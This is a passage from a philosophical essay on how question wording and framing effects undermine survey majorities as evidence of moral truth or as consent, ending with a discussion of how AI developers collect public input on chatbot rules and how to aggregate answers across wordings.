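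This matters because moral reasoning often involves weighing one intuition against another. In Andow's example, John and Jane both think it wrong to claim benefits without a legal right to them, and both think the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and Jane about the second. A yes-or-no survey would record the same answers from both, but they would probably design different benefits systems. Even a brief change in strength can have lasting effects. A student whose climate justice class always comes straight after her reproductive ethics class may take some arguments less seriously because of the timetable, which may affect what she goes on to study.

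For evidence, Andow calculates effect sizes from the experiment about Karl and the runaway train. In one of the five cases, Karl could save the workers by opening a trapdoor under a stranger. The average rating was 3.24 among people who had started with the switch and 2.12 among people who had started with the push, a large effect (d = 0.74). Both averages are on the "should not" side of the scale, and a majority of each group opposed opening the trapdoor.

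But 52% of people were against opening the trapdoor in one order and 80% in the other. The averages therefore differ partly because people gave different verdicts, so comparing them doesn't isolate a change in strength. A better test would ask the same people twice and look only at those whose verdict stayed the same.

Andow suggests that philosophers could avoid the problem by counting verdicts and ignoring their strength. Anyone who reports a survey majority already does this, so his worry applies less to a single majority than to comparing average ratings or deciding which of two popular principles should give way. He also suggests that strong convictions may be just as sensitive to wording as weak ones, even when they keep their direction. If a new wording moved everyone's ratings by the same amount, only the people near the middle would change sides.

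### A thousand voters and one wording

Individuals make mistakes, but a large sample may cancel them out. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority choosing between two answers becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, if people vote independently and each has the same better than even chance of being right.

If 1,001 voters are each right with probability 0.55, on average about 551 of them will be right, and a majority needs 501. Chance typically moves the total by about 16 votes, so a shortfall of more than 50 would be very unusual, and the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

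Now suppose an equivalent wording lowers each voter's chance of being right to 0.45. The majority of the thousand voters is then right about 0.1% of the time. If a pollster is equally likely to pick either wording, the majority is right half the time overall, which is no better than flipping a coin.

The change from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses the majority, but it could come from only 10 people in 100 changing their answers, which is close to the gap implied by the corrected average in the meta-analysis. By Demaree-Cotton's method, 90% of judgements would be unaffected. Her defence of individual intuitions may well succeed here, but it does not support treating the majority view as evidence of what is right.

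A majority can even be right less often than one person. Suppose voters are right with probability 0.60 under one wording and 0.45 under the other, and each wording is equally likely to be used. A randomly chosen voter is then right 52.5% of the time. The majority of 1,001 voters is almost always right under the first wording and almost always wrong under the second, so it is right about 50% of the time.

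Condorcet's theorem fails in these cases because the voters' mistakes are not independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, explain how this can happen even among people who never meet. If jurors tend to think better of a defendant on sunny days, one juror's vote of "innocent" is evidence that the day is sunny, and so that the other jurors are more likely to vote "innocent" too, even though none of them has influenced another. The weather is a *common cause* of their votes. It is unrelated to the defendant's guilt, and adding jurors won't cancel out its effect because it affects them too.

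Everyone in one half of a split ballot reads the same words, so a larger half-sample measures more precisely how people answer that wording but doesn't remove the wording's influence. Choosing better-qualified respondents may not help either, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that framing and order swayed philosophers as much as other academics.

Describing the voters differently does not save the theorem either. For any one wording, their mistakes are plausibly independent, but under some wordings most of them may be wrong. If we average over all wordings, they may be right more often than not, but their mistakes are no longer independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence, and says that the two assumptions are almost never justified together.

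In *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) prove a theorem with weaker assumptions. Voters may be wrong more often than right in some circumstances, as long as circumstances that help them are at least as common as those that mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but never infallible. As a group grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the circumstances are helpful plus half the chance that they are neutral.

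Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of being right under 70% of the wordings a pollster might use, and a 45% chance under the rest. A single voter is then right 52% of the time, and the majority view among 1,001 voters is right about 70% of the time. Among a million voters, it is still right only 70% of the time.

When the majority reverses between two wordings, we know that one wording led most people to the wrong answer, but not which one. If we knew, we could easily correct the error. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in a handbook chapter on jury theorems that someone who learns she is usually wrong can reverse her answers. Similarly, if we knew that talk of deaths led most people to the wrong answer, a poll with that wording would be excellent evidence for the opposite answer.

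Another remedy is to give each respondent a randomly chosen wording and count all the answers together. The wording then resembles a *private* cause, such as a bad night's sleep, which affects only one person's answer. In the example with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.45, this would raise the majority's chance of being right from about 50% to about 94%, but with 0.55 and 0.45 it would not improve that chance. The method works only if people are right more often than wrong across the whole set of wordings, and nobody knows whether they are. In the disease problem, it gives a 53% majority for the gamble, which chance could easily have reversed.

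### Majorities that survive every wording

Trusting only the majorities that hold under many wordings of a question would exclude the cases in which at least one majority must be wrong. But a majority can also hold because most people share the same mistake. In a society that kept slaves, most free citizens might well have called slavery acceptable however a pollster described it.

The value of the test therefore depends on how common such mistakes are. In a hypothetical set of 100 moral questions, each with one right answer, the majority depends on the wording for 40 questions and is the same under every wording for the other 60. For the 40, a randomly chosen wording gives the right majority half the time. Someone who tests every wording and keeps only the stable majorities is left with the 60.

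| Stable and right | Stable and wrong | Majority right if she tests one wording | Right among the stable majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 70% | 83% |
| 40 | 20 | 60% | 67% |
| 30 | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 40 | 40% | 33% |

In the top two rows, a majority that survives deserves more trust than one that she has tested only once. In the third row, the test adds nothing. In the last row, most people are wrong more often than right on the stable questions, so survival makes the majority less likely to be right.

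We can't find out which row we are in by testing more wordings. If each of 1,001 people has a 0.55 probability of choosing a particular answer, whatever the wording, the majority for that answer will survive almost any number of tests, whether the answer is right or wrong.

In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, 76% of people were against pushing the man in the footbridge case when they judged it last, and 80% when they judged it first. Someone who agrees with this majority can say it is stable because the wrongness of pushing is easy to see. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that does the most good, can say it is stable because pushing provokes strong emotion. It is hard to tell which explanation is correct, because both predict a stable majority.

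Researchers also have to vary the other common causes that might produce the mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists shared language, concepts and evidence among the influences that can make people's votes go wrong together. A pollster who rewrites a question ten times in English for Americans has varied none of these. If the majority also holds when the question is translated, appears in societies with different traditions and includes people who would lose by it, fewer shared biases could explain it. The majority in the slavery poll would probably not include slaves if the pollster asked them.

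In *Moral preference reversals*, the ranking of two killings depended on whether people judged them separately or together. A majority could therefore remain under every wording of a question about one act and still disappear when people see an alternative beside it.

A majority that persists when the question is reworded is some evidence of what is right, if there is an independent reason to think that people are usually right about questions of that kind. Without such a reason, its persistence shows only that the tested wordings did not create the majority.

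### If moral truth depends on attitudes

Jury theorems require a right answer that exists before anyone votes. Some philosophers think that moral truths depend on human attitudes, so that nothing would be right or wrong if nobody cared about anything. Their views change the argument in different ways.

The crudest version of the view that majority opinion determines what is right is that the right policy for a society is whatever most of its members say is right when asked. A majority could then never be mistaken. But if two equivalent wordings produced opposite majorities, the same policy would be both right and not right. A defender could reply that the policy is right under one description and wrong under the other. That would mean an official could make a policy right by describing it differently, and few people would accept this.

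Dietrich and Spiekermann exclude views of this kind from *Independent Opinions?*, because the people whose opinions are being tested can't also make those opinions correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows for a more careful version, in which a society has built up its moral standards before the vote. The right answer is then the one that fits those standards, and people can be wrong about it, as they can about the rules of their own language. Framing effects are still errors on this view, and the bound of 47% still holds.

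A majority that survives rewording is better evidence, however, if what is right depends on the attitudes people would keep after hearing every description and learning the relevant facts. On that view, a preference that everyone would keep isn't a bias. This removes some of the "stable and wrong" cases from the table, but not those in which people would change their minds if they knew more. The view also assumes that people have settled attitudes for a survey to discover. If they have only a mixture of conflicting reasons, as Zaller and Feldman suggest, there may be no fact about which of two opposite majorities is correct.

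Other philosophers hold that a moral claim is true or false relative to the attitudes of the person who makes it. Two people who disagree about the disease problem could then both be right. Only people who would change their answer when the wording changes must be wrong under one of the two wordings. They make up at least 50 in every 100 students, so the minimum error rate falls from 47% to 25%.

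The wording of a question can also affect whether it has a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of Britain's membership of the European Union. Asking voters whether they *prefer* to stay collects preferences, which can't be true or false, while whether membership is *better for the UK* seems to be a question of fact. The 2016 referendum asked whether the country *should* remain or leave. Whether that has a correct answer depends on what "should" means and on which account of moral truth is right.

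## Whether an unstable majority can count as consent

People can consent to a rule that turns out to be wrong, so a majority that changes with the wording might still entitle someone to act, even if it is poor evidence of what is right. A patient's signature entitles a surgeon to operate in the same way. Philosophers have argued over whether it still does if the patient would have refused had the operation been described differently. Her case is simpler than a vote, so it is a good place to start.

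People consent to something only as they understand it. Someone who lends a friend her car to go shopping hasn't agreed to let him race it, even if he brings it back on time and undamaged. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, the person who gives consent and the person who receives it must share an understanding of how it changes what each owes the other. Consent must also be voluntary. The Nuremberg Code, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011) describes as a response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments, calls a research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

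### One surgery, two descriptions

Suppose a patient agrees to an operation when her surgeon says that 90% of people survive it, but would have refused if he had said that 10% die. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to imagine choosing between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better odds of being alive after five years, but 10 patients in 100 died during or soon after the operation. When the researchers gave the odds as survival, 82% chose surgery, and when they gave them as deaths, 56% did. If nobody would have chosen surgery only when the odds were given as deaths, nearly a third of the people who chose it in the survival version did so only because of the description.

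In 2011, the philosopher Jason Hanna questioned the importance of consent using the case of a patient who agrees to surgery when told that "90% survive" but would refuse if told that "10% die". She has a right not to be cut open, which she waives by consenting. Hanna thinks both descriptions are relevant. Her agreement under one suggests that she has waived her right, but the fact that she would refuse under the other suggests that she has kept it. We can't go only by the description she heard, because the surgeon's permission would then depend on "something as trivial as how the question is asked", a phrase that the philosopher Samuel Director quotes in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* (2024). Hanna concludes that the patient's choice doesn't determine whether the surgeon may operate. According to Director, Hanna would have doctors use framing to steer patients towards the medically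 better option.

Hanna's reasoning is hardest to accept when the patient says no. If the surgeon mentions the 10% who die and she refuses, her refusal depends on the wording as much as her agreement would have. The reasoning seems to make her refusal irrelevant too, yet few people think a surgeon may operate on a competent adult who has told him not to. Requiring agreement under every relevant description would rule out that operation, but the surgeon would also have to turn away a woman who knows the odds and is asking him to operate. Luke Gelinas rejects Hanna's claim in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* (2015), arguing that a tendency to reverse one's choice between equivalent descriptions doesn't by itself invalidate consent.

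Chwang's *Consent's Been Framed* treats framing as the same kind of problem as ignorance. Someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing how often cyclists get hurt, or because the seller said that 90% of riders are satisfied, even if hearing that 10% are dissatisfied would have put her off. Surgery is different because more is at stake and because doctors can master medical facts that patients can't. Doctors must therefore inform their patients, and Chwang argues that the same reasons oblige them to deal with framing. A patient who can't reason consistently has less control over her decision, as does a patient who doesn't know the risks.

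He rejects the easy remedies. The surgeon can't assume that the patient would have agreed if framing didn't affect her, because the surgeon can't check this and because we want her actual agreement. Giving both figures may not help, since she may be swayed more by whichever she hears first. Even a pie chart's colours could influence her, for example if she pays more attention to red than to blue.

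Chwang proposes changing how the patient thinks instead of looking for neutral words. The surgeon could explain that the two figures mean the same thing and that people react to them differently. He could also have her list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment, which eliminated the framing effect in a study that Chwang cites. Framing no longer threatens her consent if she would have said yes under any other description.

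It's uncertain how often explanation would work. Director is very doubtful, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no less affected by framing after thinking about other ways to describe a case. If explanation fails, Chwang thinks the answer depends on what consent is for. A patient who can't stop the wording from influencing her is not competent to consent if the purpose is a fully rational decision, but an honest effort to explain may be enough if the purpose is to give her a reasonable chance to say no.

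Director thinks that Hanna asks too much of consent. People agree to plans with friends because they happen to be in a good mood, and their agreement still counts. A waiter wouldn't refuse to bring a customer a salad because the customer would have ordered steak if the waiter had mentioned it. Competent adults can be inconsistent, but Director thinks this doesn't entitle anyone to overrule them. He also denies that medicine is special, since buying a house also involves high stakes and estate agents who choose their words carefully.

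The waiter example is a poor parallel, because a customer who hears about the steak learns something new, while a patient who hears "10% die" does not. Director also relies on our intuitions about which transactions are consensual. Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent*, tested more than two dozen scenarios and found that most lay people think consent is compatible with fraud. If ordinary judgement counts agreement obtained by fraud as consent, it can't settle which agreements entitle a surgeon to operate. Still, I can't think of anyone better suited than the patient to decide about her own body.

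Even so, Director's main point survives: she knows the odds, she has made a choice, and it is her operation.

### From one patient to a majority

A survey answer is at most agreement to a proposal as the question describes it. When rewording the question reverses the majority, Hanna's puzzle arises again, but Director's solution no longer works. His solution relies on what the patient actually chose, whereas a split ballot, which gives different wordings to different groups, produces two actual majorities, one for the proposal and one against.

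The puzzle remains even if most people say yes under each wording, because fewer than half might say yes under both. If p% agree under one wording and q% under the other, the share who would agree under both is at most the smaller of p and q, but it can be as low as p + q − 100, or zero if that is negative.

| Case | Support under each version | Share who would agree under both |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, certain programme | 72% and 22% | 0% to 22% |
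| Gallup on assisted dying, 2013 | 70% and 51% | 21% to 51% |
| Surgery for lung cancer | 82% and 56% | 38% to 56% |
| Diverting the trolley, two orders | 94% and 78% | 72% to 78% |

Most people in McNeil's experiment chose surgery under each description, but as few as 38% may have been willing to choose it under both. Someone applying Chwang's standard to a vote would count only people who would agree however the proposal was worded. They can be sure of a majority only if the percentages who agree under each of the two wordings add up to more than 150. Otherwise, they have to ask the same people about both wordings.

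A majority's agreement also binds the people who refused. A patient who signs a consent form gives up only her own rights, but when 45% of voters oppose a rule and lose, they have to live under it too. People often argue that the minority should accept the rule because more of their fellow citizens supported it. But if an equivalent description of the rule would have put the minority in the majority, they lost because of the question's wording, which is a much weaker reason to accept the result.

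Chwang's reasons for expecting more of surgeons than of bicycle sellers apply here too. A law or a company's instructions for its chatbot can affect millions of people. The people who draft the survey question may also have tested wordings that respondents never see.

### Who chose the wording

In 1997, voters in Houston decided whether to end the city's affirmative action programmes. The original proposal would have asked them to ban discrimination and "preferential treatment". Californians had approved a ban with that wording the year before, and polls suggested that Houston would do the same. The City Council changed the question to ask specifically about banning affirmative action in city contracting and hiring, and 55% voted against the ban. *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?* (Bartels, 2003) quotes a New York Times report that the legal effect was the same under either wording.

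Nobody ran a split ballot, so we can't be sure that the original wording would have passed. But if it would have, and the councillors knew this, they settled the outcome when they chose the words, and they could hardly say afterwards that the voters had authorised the programmes. Their opponents would have had the same problem if they had won with wording they picked because it would win.

A split ballot assigns question wordings at random, so nobody can manipulate the result by choosing the wording. A majority for one wording still doesn't give anyone a mandate, because the same public would have refused if given the other wording.

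Director replies to complaints about manipulation that a surgeon has to describe the operation somehow, and any description will push the patient towards some choice, so the surgeon may as well push her towards the option that best achieves what she wants. Director considers an objection based on a case from the philosopher Robert Noggle. A man on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door. Director answers that the man should bump people only in ways that do no harm or do them some good.

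This defence is much weaker for votes. A surgeon can find out that his patient wants to live and choose his words accordingly, but a council that already knew what the voters wanted would not need to ask them. If it doesn't know and words the question to favour what it thinks best, it is relying on its own judgement rather than their consent.

Who chose the wording matters less to someone who cites the majority as evidence of what is right. That person needs to know how often the wording misleads people, and a slanted question misleads them equally whether it was chosen to manipulate them or picked at random. If a council slants a question and happens to push voters towards the right answer, the majority is correct, but the council still can't claim the majority's consent.

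Randomly assigning each respondent a wording can make a majority better evidence, but it doesn't help establish consent. The total combines people who agreed to one description with people who agreed to another, and the pollster doesn't know how many would have agreed to both.

### Whether there is a public will to consult

Bartels holds that citizens have *attitudes* but not *preferences*, meaning that their values and beliefs are real but not complete or consistent enough to rank policies. In surveys from 1984 to 1986, between 20% and 25% of Americans said that the country was spending too little on "welfare", while 63% to 65% said so when the question read "assistance to the poor". Bartels thinks that both groups were expressing real attitudes, not making up answers because they lacked an opinion, and that there was no truer public view for the wording to distort.

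"Welfare" may suggest cash payments, while "assistance to the poor" could include school meals. Bartels dismisses such distinctions, but they matter for consent, because someone who wants to spend more on meals hasn't agreed to larger cash payments.

Bartels's example about abortion is harder to explain away. In 1996, about 40% of respondents in a national survey said the law should always leave the decision about abortion to the woman. A year later, 39% of those people favoured a law against certain late-term abortions. Some may have changed their minds, but Bartels thinks it simpler to accept that people never mean "always" literally when they give their opinions in surveys.

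Bartels also asks which result a referendum should follow when an extra consideration changes the answer. In the 1948 poll about communist reporters, support was twice as high among people who had first been asked about American reporters abroad. Bartels suspects that most observers would prefer the higher figure, because those respondents had taken one more relevant point into account. But nobody can raise every relevant point, so somebody has to decide which ones voters should have in mind. Choosing the points that reveal what voters prefer would be circular, because what they prefer depends on which points they have in mind.

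If theorists can't find a better answer, Bartels thinks we may have to settle for what the political scientist William Riker called a "popular veto", in which voters intermittently block what politicians are doing. That falls well short of consent, because voters who throw out a government haven't agreed to whatever the next one does.

Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, accepts that preferences depend on context but traces the problem to scholars' expectation that citizens form preferences first and representatives then respond to them. On her view, representatives help to form the preferences, and even the groups they speak for, by drawing people into politics. In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), she says that people tend to see leadership and manipulation as opposites, and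 to think of a leader as someone who helps people with a trouble they already feel but can't quite name. According to New Books Network's summary, her 2021 book argues that fears about manipulation are overwrought because they rest on a mistaken idea of how representation works.

If influence alone doesn't make a result illegitimate, Disch needs some other way to tell good influence from bad. Her measure is *reflexivity*, which she applies to the political system as a whole. Roughly, a system is reflexive if people can object to what representatives say on their behalf and their objections can make a difference. By this measure, the Houston vote looks better than it did, because the council debated the wording in public and opponents challenged it in court. An opinion poll looks worse, because respondents can't challenge the wording. But people can object only to a slant they notice, and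 someone who reads a single wording may not know that another would have changed her answer.

In *Framing Democracy* (2012), the philosopher Jamie Terence Kelly argues that democratic theorists should stop assuming that voters are rational and should consider framing effects when judging which forms of democracy are feasible. He considers several remedies, including more political speech, public education and ways of protecting outcomes from flawed decisions. A court that strikes down a misleading ballot question, for instance, can protect people from a result they didn't intend, but its ruling doesn't create the missing consent. Anyone who wants consent therefore has more reason to look at speech and education.

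### What debate changes

Outside surveys, people often hear more than one description of an issue, because opponents supply others. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) tested how competing descriptions affect people's answers. When they asked whether a hate group should be free to hold a rally "given the importance of free speech", 85% said yes, compared with 45% when the wording was "given the risk of violence". Other respondents read both considerations together, and their answers followed their underlying values more closely. There is more reason to say that people consented if they answered from their own values after hearing both sides than if they heard only one.

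Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) tested equivalent wordings of several problems, including the disease problem. People who read one wording and answered alone showed the usual framing effects. These effects shrank, and often disappeared, among people who also read the opposite wording and among those who, before answering, discussed the problem in small groups whose members had read different wordings. Discussion reduced the effects less reliably when everyone in the group had read the same wording.

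Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) found much the same in an earlier experiment, using articles that stressed different sides of campaign finance reform. Conversation removed the articles' influence among people with conflicting perspectives but had no effect among people who shared one. Discussion alone is therefore not enough to remove the effect of framing, and a group that starts from one description may never think of the other.

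Druckman's results also count against Chwang's worry that patients will stick with the first figure they hear. They don't remove the worry, because a gap of about 10 points remained in DeKay's study when people read both halves of the outcome.

Competition does not put the two sides on an equal footing either. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman showed adults and students different combinations of arguments about urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it, and competition changed the influence of framing but did not eliminate it. It is encouraging that a campaign can't win by repetition alone, but the arguments people find strongest are not always the most relevant, and a frightening story may persuade more people than a sound statistic.

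The Houston vote is a reason not to expect too much from debate. Voters there had ample opportunity to hear both sides, yet Bartels reports that most observers seem to have believed the measure would have passed with its original wording. Those observers may have been wrong, because a poll can't show how people would have voted after a different campaign.

Some theorists want more careful debate. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of citizens meets to study an issue, question experts and talk in small groups with moderators. The organisers then record the participants' opinions. Critics worry that discussion makes people conform, drives groups to extremes or lets privileged members dominate.

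In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Fishkin and three colleagues looked for these distortions in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue. They found no strong or routine tendency toward any of them. Opinions within groups converged slightly, but on average they also moved slightly away from the extremes and from the views of privileged members. The researchers argue that deliberation helps to undo outside influences on people's opinions.

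These results are reassuring about group discussion, but they don't show whether wording matters less afterwards. Organisers could test this by giving random halves of a sample different wordings before and after the discussion, and checking whether the gap between their answers narrowed. Bartels doubts that a few days of what he calls "democracy camp" would reconcile people's attitudes to "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". But he cites no such experiment, and Druckman's results with mixed groups give some reason to be more hopeful.

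A deeper objection is that organisers frame deliberation too, by choosing the topic, the briefing papers, the experts and the answer options on the final questionnaire. Fishkin and his colleagues found that the distortions they measured depended on the design. An organiser seeking a particular result could slant a whole weekend of deliberation instead of a single question, and the result would look more authoritative than a poll's because the participants had studied the issue.

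This problem is less serious when participants can do something about it. People who spend several days on an issue are more likely than survey respondents to notice that a question leaves something out. If they can call their own experts, rewrite the options or reject the question, the organisers have less control over the result, and the majority has a better claim to have consented. Participants who can only choose among the answers they are given have agreed at most to the organisers' version of the proposal.

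## How those who write rules for AI behaviour could choose among wordings

When a company asks the public how its chatbot should behave, it usually writes the question, picks the cases and drafts most of the answers. Any of these choices could reverse the majority, so the company needs a way to check whether one did and a plan for what to do next.

### What developers and researchers have asked

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants could vote on existing rules or add their own on Polis, an online platform where people agree or disagree with short statements. Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions and gives each statement a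 score for *group-aware consensus*, which is roughly the groups' rates of agreement multiplied together. A statement that divides the groups therefore gets a low score.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the research paper on the exercise, reports that participants submitted 275 statements, with a median score of 0.70. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 different ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. If two groups agree equally, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to reach that score. A new wording is therefore unlikely to turn a majority against a rule that passed, but it could easily drop the rule below the cut-off. If a less favourable wording lowered approval by 0.22 standard deviations, the corrected average from the meta-analysis of framing effects, agreement in each group would fall from 85% to about 79%, and the score would fall to about 0.63.

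The team counted ideas rather than statements, which suggests that some statements repeated others in different words. Comparing the votes on these near-duplicates would be an easy way to test how wording affects votes. The test would be weaker than a split ballot, because Polis doesn't show different versions of a rule to random halves of the voters.

OpenAI's August 2025 survey asked people to rank possible replies to prompts, so it covered particular cases instead of general rules. Each participant judged replies to between 5 and 20 prompts and scored a list of criteria for a good reply. OpenAI had a model write three of the four replies to each prompt to represent different opinions about the best answer. Participants lived in 19 countries and had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI reports no test of alternative wordings.

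OpenAI also had a model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. The company warns that a sentence in the Spec can have several interpretations, which would lead to different rankings. The agreement rate could therefore change if OpenAI reworded either the replies or the Spec.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used criteria for model behaviour. For each prompt, participants rated six supplied criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add and rate their own. For a prompt asking whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion was that the model "hints that those less-well off are lazy". Its average rating was negative.

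The researchers then used language models and human reviewers to produce a shorter list called CoVal-core. They rewrote every criterion to describe something a reply should do, merged the repeats, and kept up to four per prompt. The criterion about laziness became an instruction not to imply that poorer people are lazy. Rewriting criteria this way assumes that someone who gives −8 to a reply for doing something would give +8 to a reply for not doing it. The experiments on "forbid" and "not allow" give reason to check this assumption, but the participants gave their ratings before the rewriting, so those ratings can't test it.

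In a follow-up study with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, whether the researchers used the full list of criteria or the short one. The two lists also ranked pairs of replies the same way about 90% of the time, so rewriting and shortening the criteria made little difference to the scores. But both lists come from the same original ratings, so we can't tell from this comparison whether people would have rated the criteria differently if they had been worded differently. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the supplied criteria may have anchored people's answers, and they report no test of other wordings.

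Surveys meant for governments have the same gap. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Participants chose one proposal from each pair and rated both. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They also randomised the order of the topics (work, policing and warfare) and introduced each with a balanced account of benefits and risks.

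People chose the safety proposals about 56% of the time, 12 points more often than the innovation proposals. The preferences for government and for international rules were about a quarter as large. The study randomised what the proposals would do, not how the same proposal was worded. A framing effect of 0.22 can reverse a majority of 56%, and a much smaller one could reverse the other two. Still, people preferred safety in all seven countries, though not clearly in China, and respondents across those countries presumably answered in several languages.

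### One wording that matches the rule

A rule-writer who can use only one wording should choose the one closest to how the rule will work. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes *hard rules*, which neither users nor developers can override, from *defaults*, which apply until someone asks for something else. Suppose a survey asks whether a chatbot should avoid graphic violence in stories. People who want a permanent ban and people who only want a default could both say yes. To tell these groups apart, the rule-writer would have to ask separately about a ban that no user can lift and a setting that adults can change.

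The answers offered in a survey should match what the system can do. The argument over the Moral Machine was partly about equal treatment, an answer that doesn't settle whom a car should hit. Chatbots usually have more options than cars. They can answer, decline, set out both sides or ask the user what she wants, so a survey that offers only two replies may leave out the one most people would prefer.

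Matching works well when wordings differ in content, such as whether doctors or patients take the final step in assisted dying. It can't be used to choose between equivalent wordings, because "200 saved" and "400 die" match the programme equally well. Stating both how many are saved and how many die reduces the problem but, as DeKay found, doesn't remove it.

A general rule for a chatbot also has to cover requests that are worded differently. One user will ask how doctors can end her father's suffering, and another will ask how doctors can help his father commit suicide. A poll that uses either user's wording therefore matches only some of the cases.

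### Random wordings, averaged

Rule-writers who see no reason to prefer one wording can give each respondent a randomly chosen one and average the results. Nobody can then sway the outcome by choosing the wording that favours their side. This is inexpensive because it needs only one survey with several versions of a question.

Averaging across wordings has a drawback, because people who follow the wording pull the average towards 50%. Suppose 45 in every 100 people favour a rule under either of two wordings, 15 oppose it under either, and 40 go along with whichever wording they read. Support is 85% under the favourable wording and 45% under the other, for an average of 65%. If the rule needs a two-thirds majority, it fails on the average, although 75% of the 60 people whose answers don't depend on the wording favour it. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing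 Effects*, make this point about referendums and suggest that the answers of consistent voters may be the best guide in such cases.

An average also hides the instability, so anyone who reports one should publish the separate results too.

### Accepting only what wins under every wording

A stricter approach accepts an answer only if it has a majority under every wording tested. It adapts an idea from welfare economics, which tries to infer what is good for people from their choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, consider a person whose choice changes with the circumstances, although nothing relevant to her welfare has changed. They propose, roughly, that option x is better for her than option y only if she never chooses y when x is available. If her choices conflict, the economist should accept that they don't show which option is better for her.

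This rule never overrules what somebody chose, but it often gives no answer, and each added wording makes an answer less likely. Sampling error makes this worse. Suppose 54% of the public favours a proposal under each of ten wordings, and a pollster puts each wording to a separate sample of 500 people. The chance that at least one sample will show support below half is about 31%. The norm-setter should therefore reject a majority only if a wording lowers it by more than chance could explain.

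Bernheim and Rangel wrote about one person's choices, and part of their case doesn't carry over to majorities. They prove that their comparisons never go round in a circle, so there is no risk of finding x better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. Majorities can do this even when wording has no effect. Suppose a chatbot can refuse a request, answer it, or answer with a warning, and the public consists of three equal groups with these preferences:

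| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse | Warn | Answer |
| B | Warn | Answer | Refuse |
| C | Answer | Refuse | Warn |

Two-thirds of people might prefer refusing to warning, two-thirds warning to simply answering, and two-thirds simply answering to refusing. Even if these majorities held under every wording, they would not settle what the developer should do, because a majority would prefer another option to whichever one the developer chose. Anyone writing rules with more than two options to choose from therefore needs a voting rule as well as a policy on wording.

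### Counting consistent respondents

Goldin and Reck offer a way to estimate what consistent respondents think even when each person sees only one wording. Let H be support under the more favourable wording and L support under the less favourable one. If nobody moves against the wording, the people who say yes despite the less favourable wording would say yes to either, so they make up a share L of the public. The people who say no despite the favourable wording would say no to either, and their share is 1 − H. The rest go along with the wording. Support among consistent respondents is therefore

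L / (L + 1 − H)

In the disease problem, H is 72% and L is 22%, so 50% of the students are consistent. Of those, 22/50, or 44%, support the certain programme.

The table compares this estimate with the other methods, using results from earlier experiments and polls.

| Case | Support under each version | Average | Winner under both versions | Share who are consistent | Support among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
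| Disease problem, certain programme | 72% and 22% | 47% | None | 50% | 44% |
| Abortion poll, 1979 | 61% and 48% | 54.5% | None | 87% | 55% |
| Gallup on assisted dying, 2014 | 69% and 58% | 63.5% | In favour | 89% | 65% |
| Diverting the trolley, two orders | 94% and 78% | 86% | In favour | 84% | 93% |

Assisted dying has majority support under every method, including a single matched wording, because both of Gallup's questions found a majority. For the disease problem, a single wording gives a clear majority, but the other methods show that the public has not given a clear answer.

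The average and the consistent respondents are always on the same side of 50% when there are two wordings with equal weight. A little algebra shows why:

consistent support − ½ = (average − ½) / (1 − (H − L))

The last bracket is the share of people whose answer stays the same across wordings. Leaving out people whose answer changes with the wording makes the lead larger but can't change which side is ahead. A rule-writer who needs only a simple majority can therefore use the average, while one who needs two-thirds has to decide whether to count the people whose answer changes.

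The larger lead is also less certain. With about 150 students for each wording in the disease problem, chance could move the average (47%) by around 5 points either way and the consistent share (44%) by around 10, so neither is clearly below half.

### What the formula assumes

Goldin and Reck's formula depends on four assumptions.

The wording must not change what people are choosing between. This holds for the disease problem but not for Gallup's pair, which describes two different acts, so someone who says yes to one and no to the other may be consistent. The 65% in the table therefore only illustrates how the formula works. Gallup's results do support the claim that a majority favoured each of two related proposals. The abortion and trolley cases have a milder version of the same problem, because the earlier question may have changed how people understood the later one. The table counts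 Gallup's undecided respondents as not in favour, and leaving them out would raise the 65% to about 68%.

Chance must decide who sees which wording, as it does in a split ballot.

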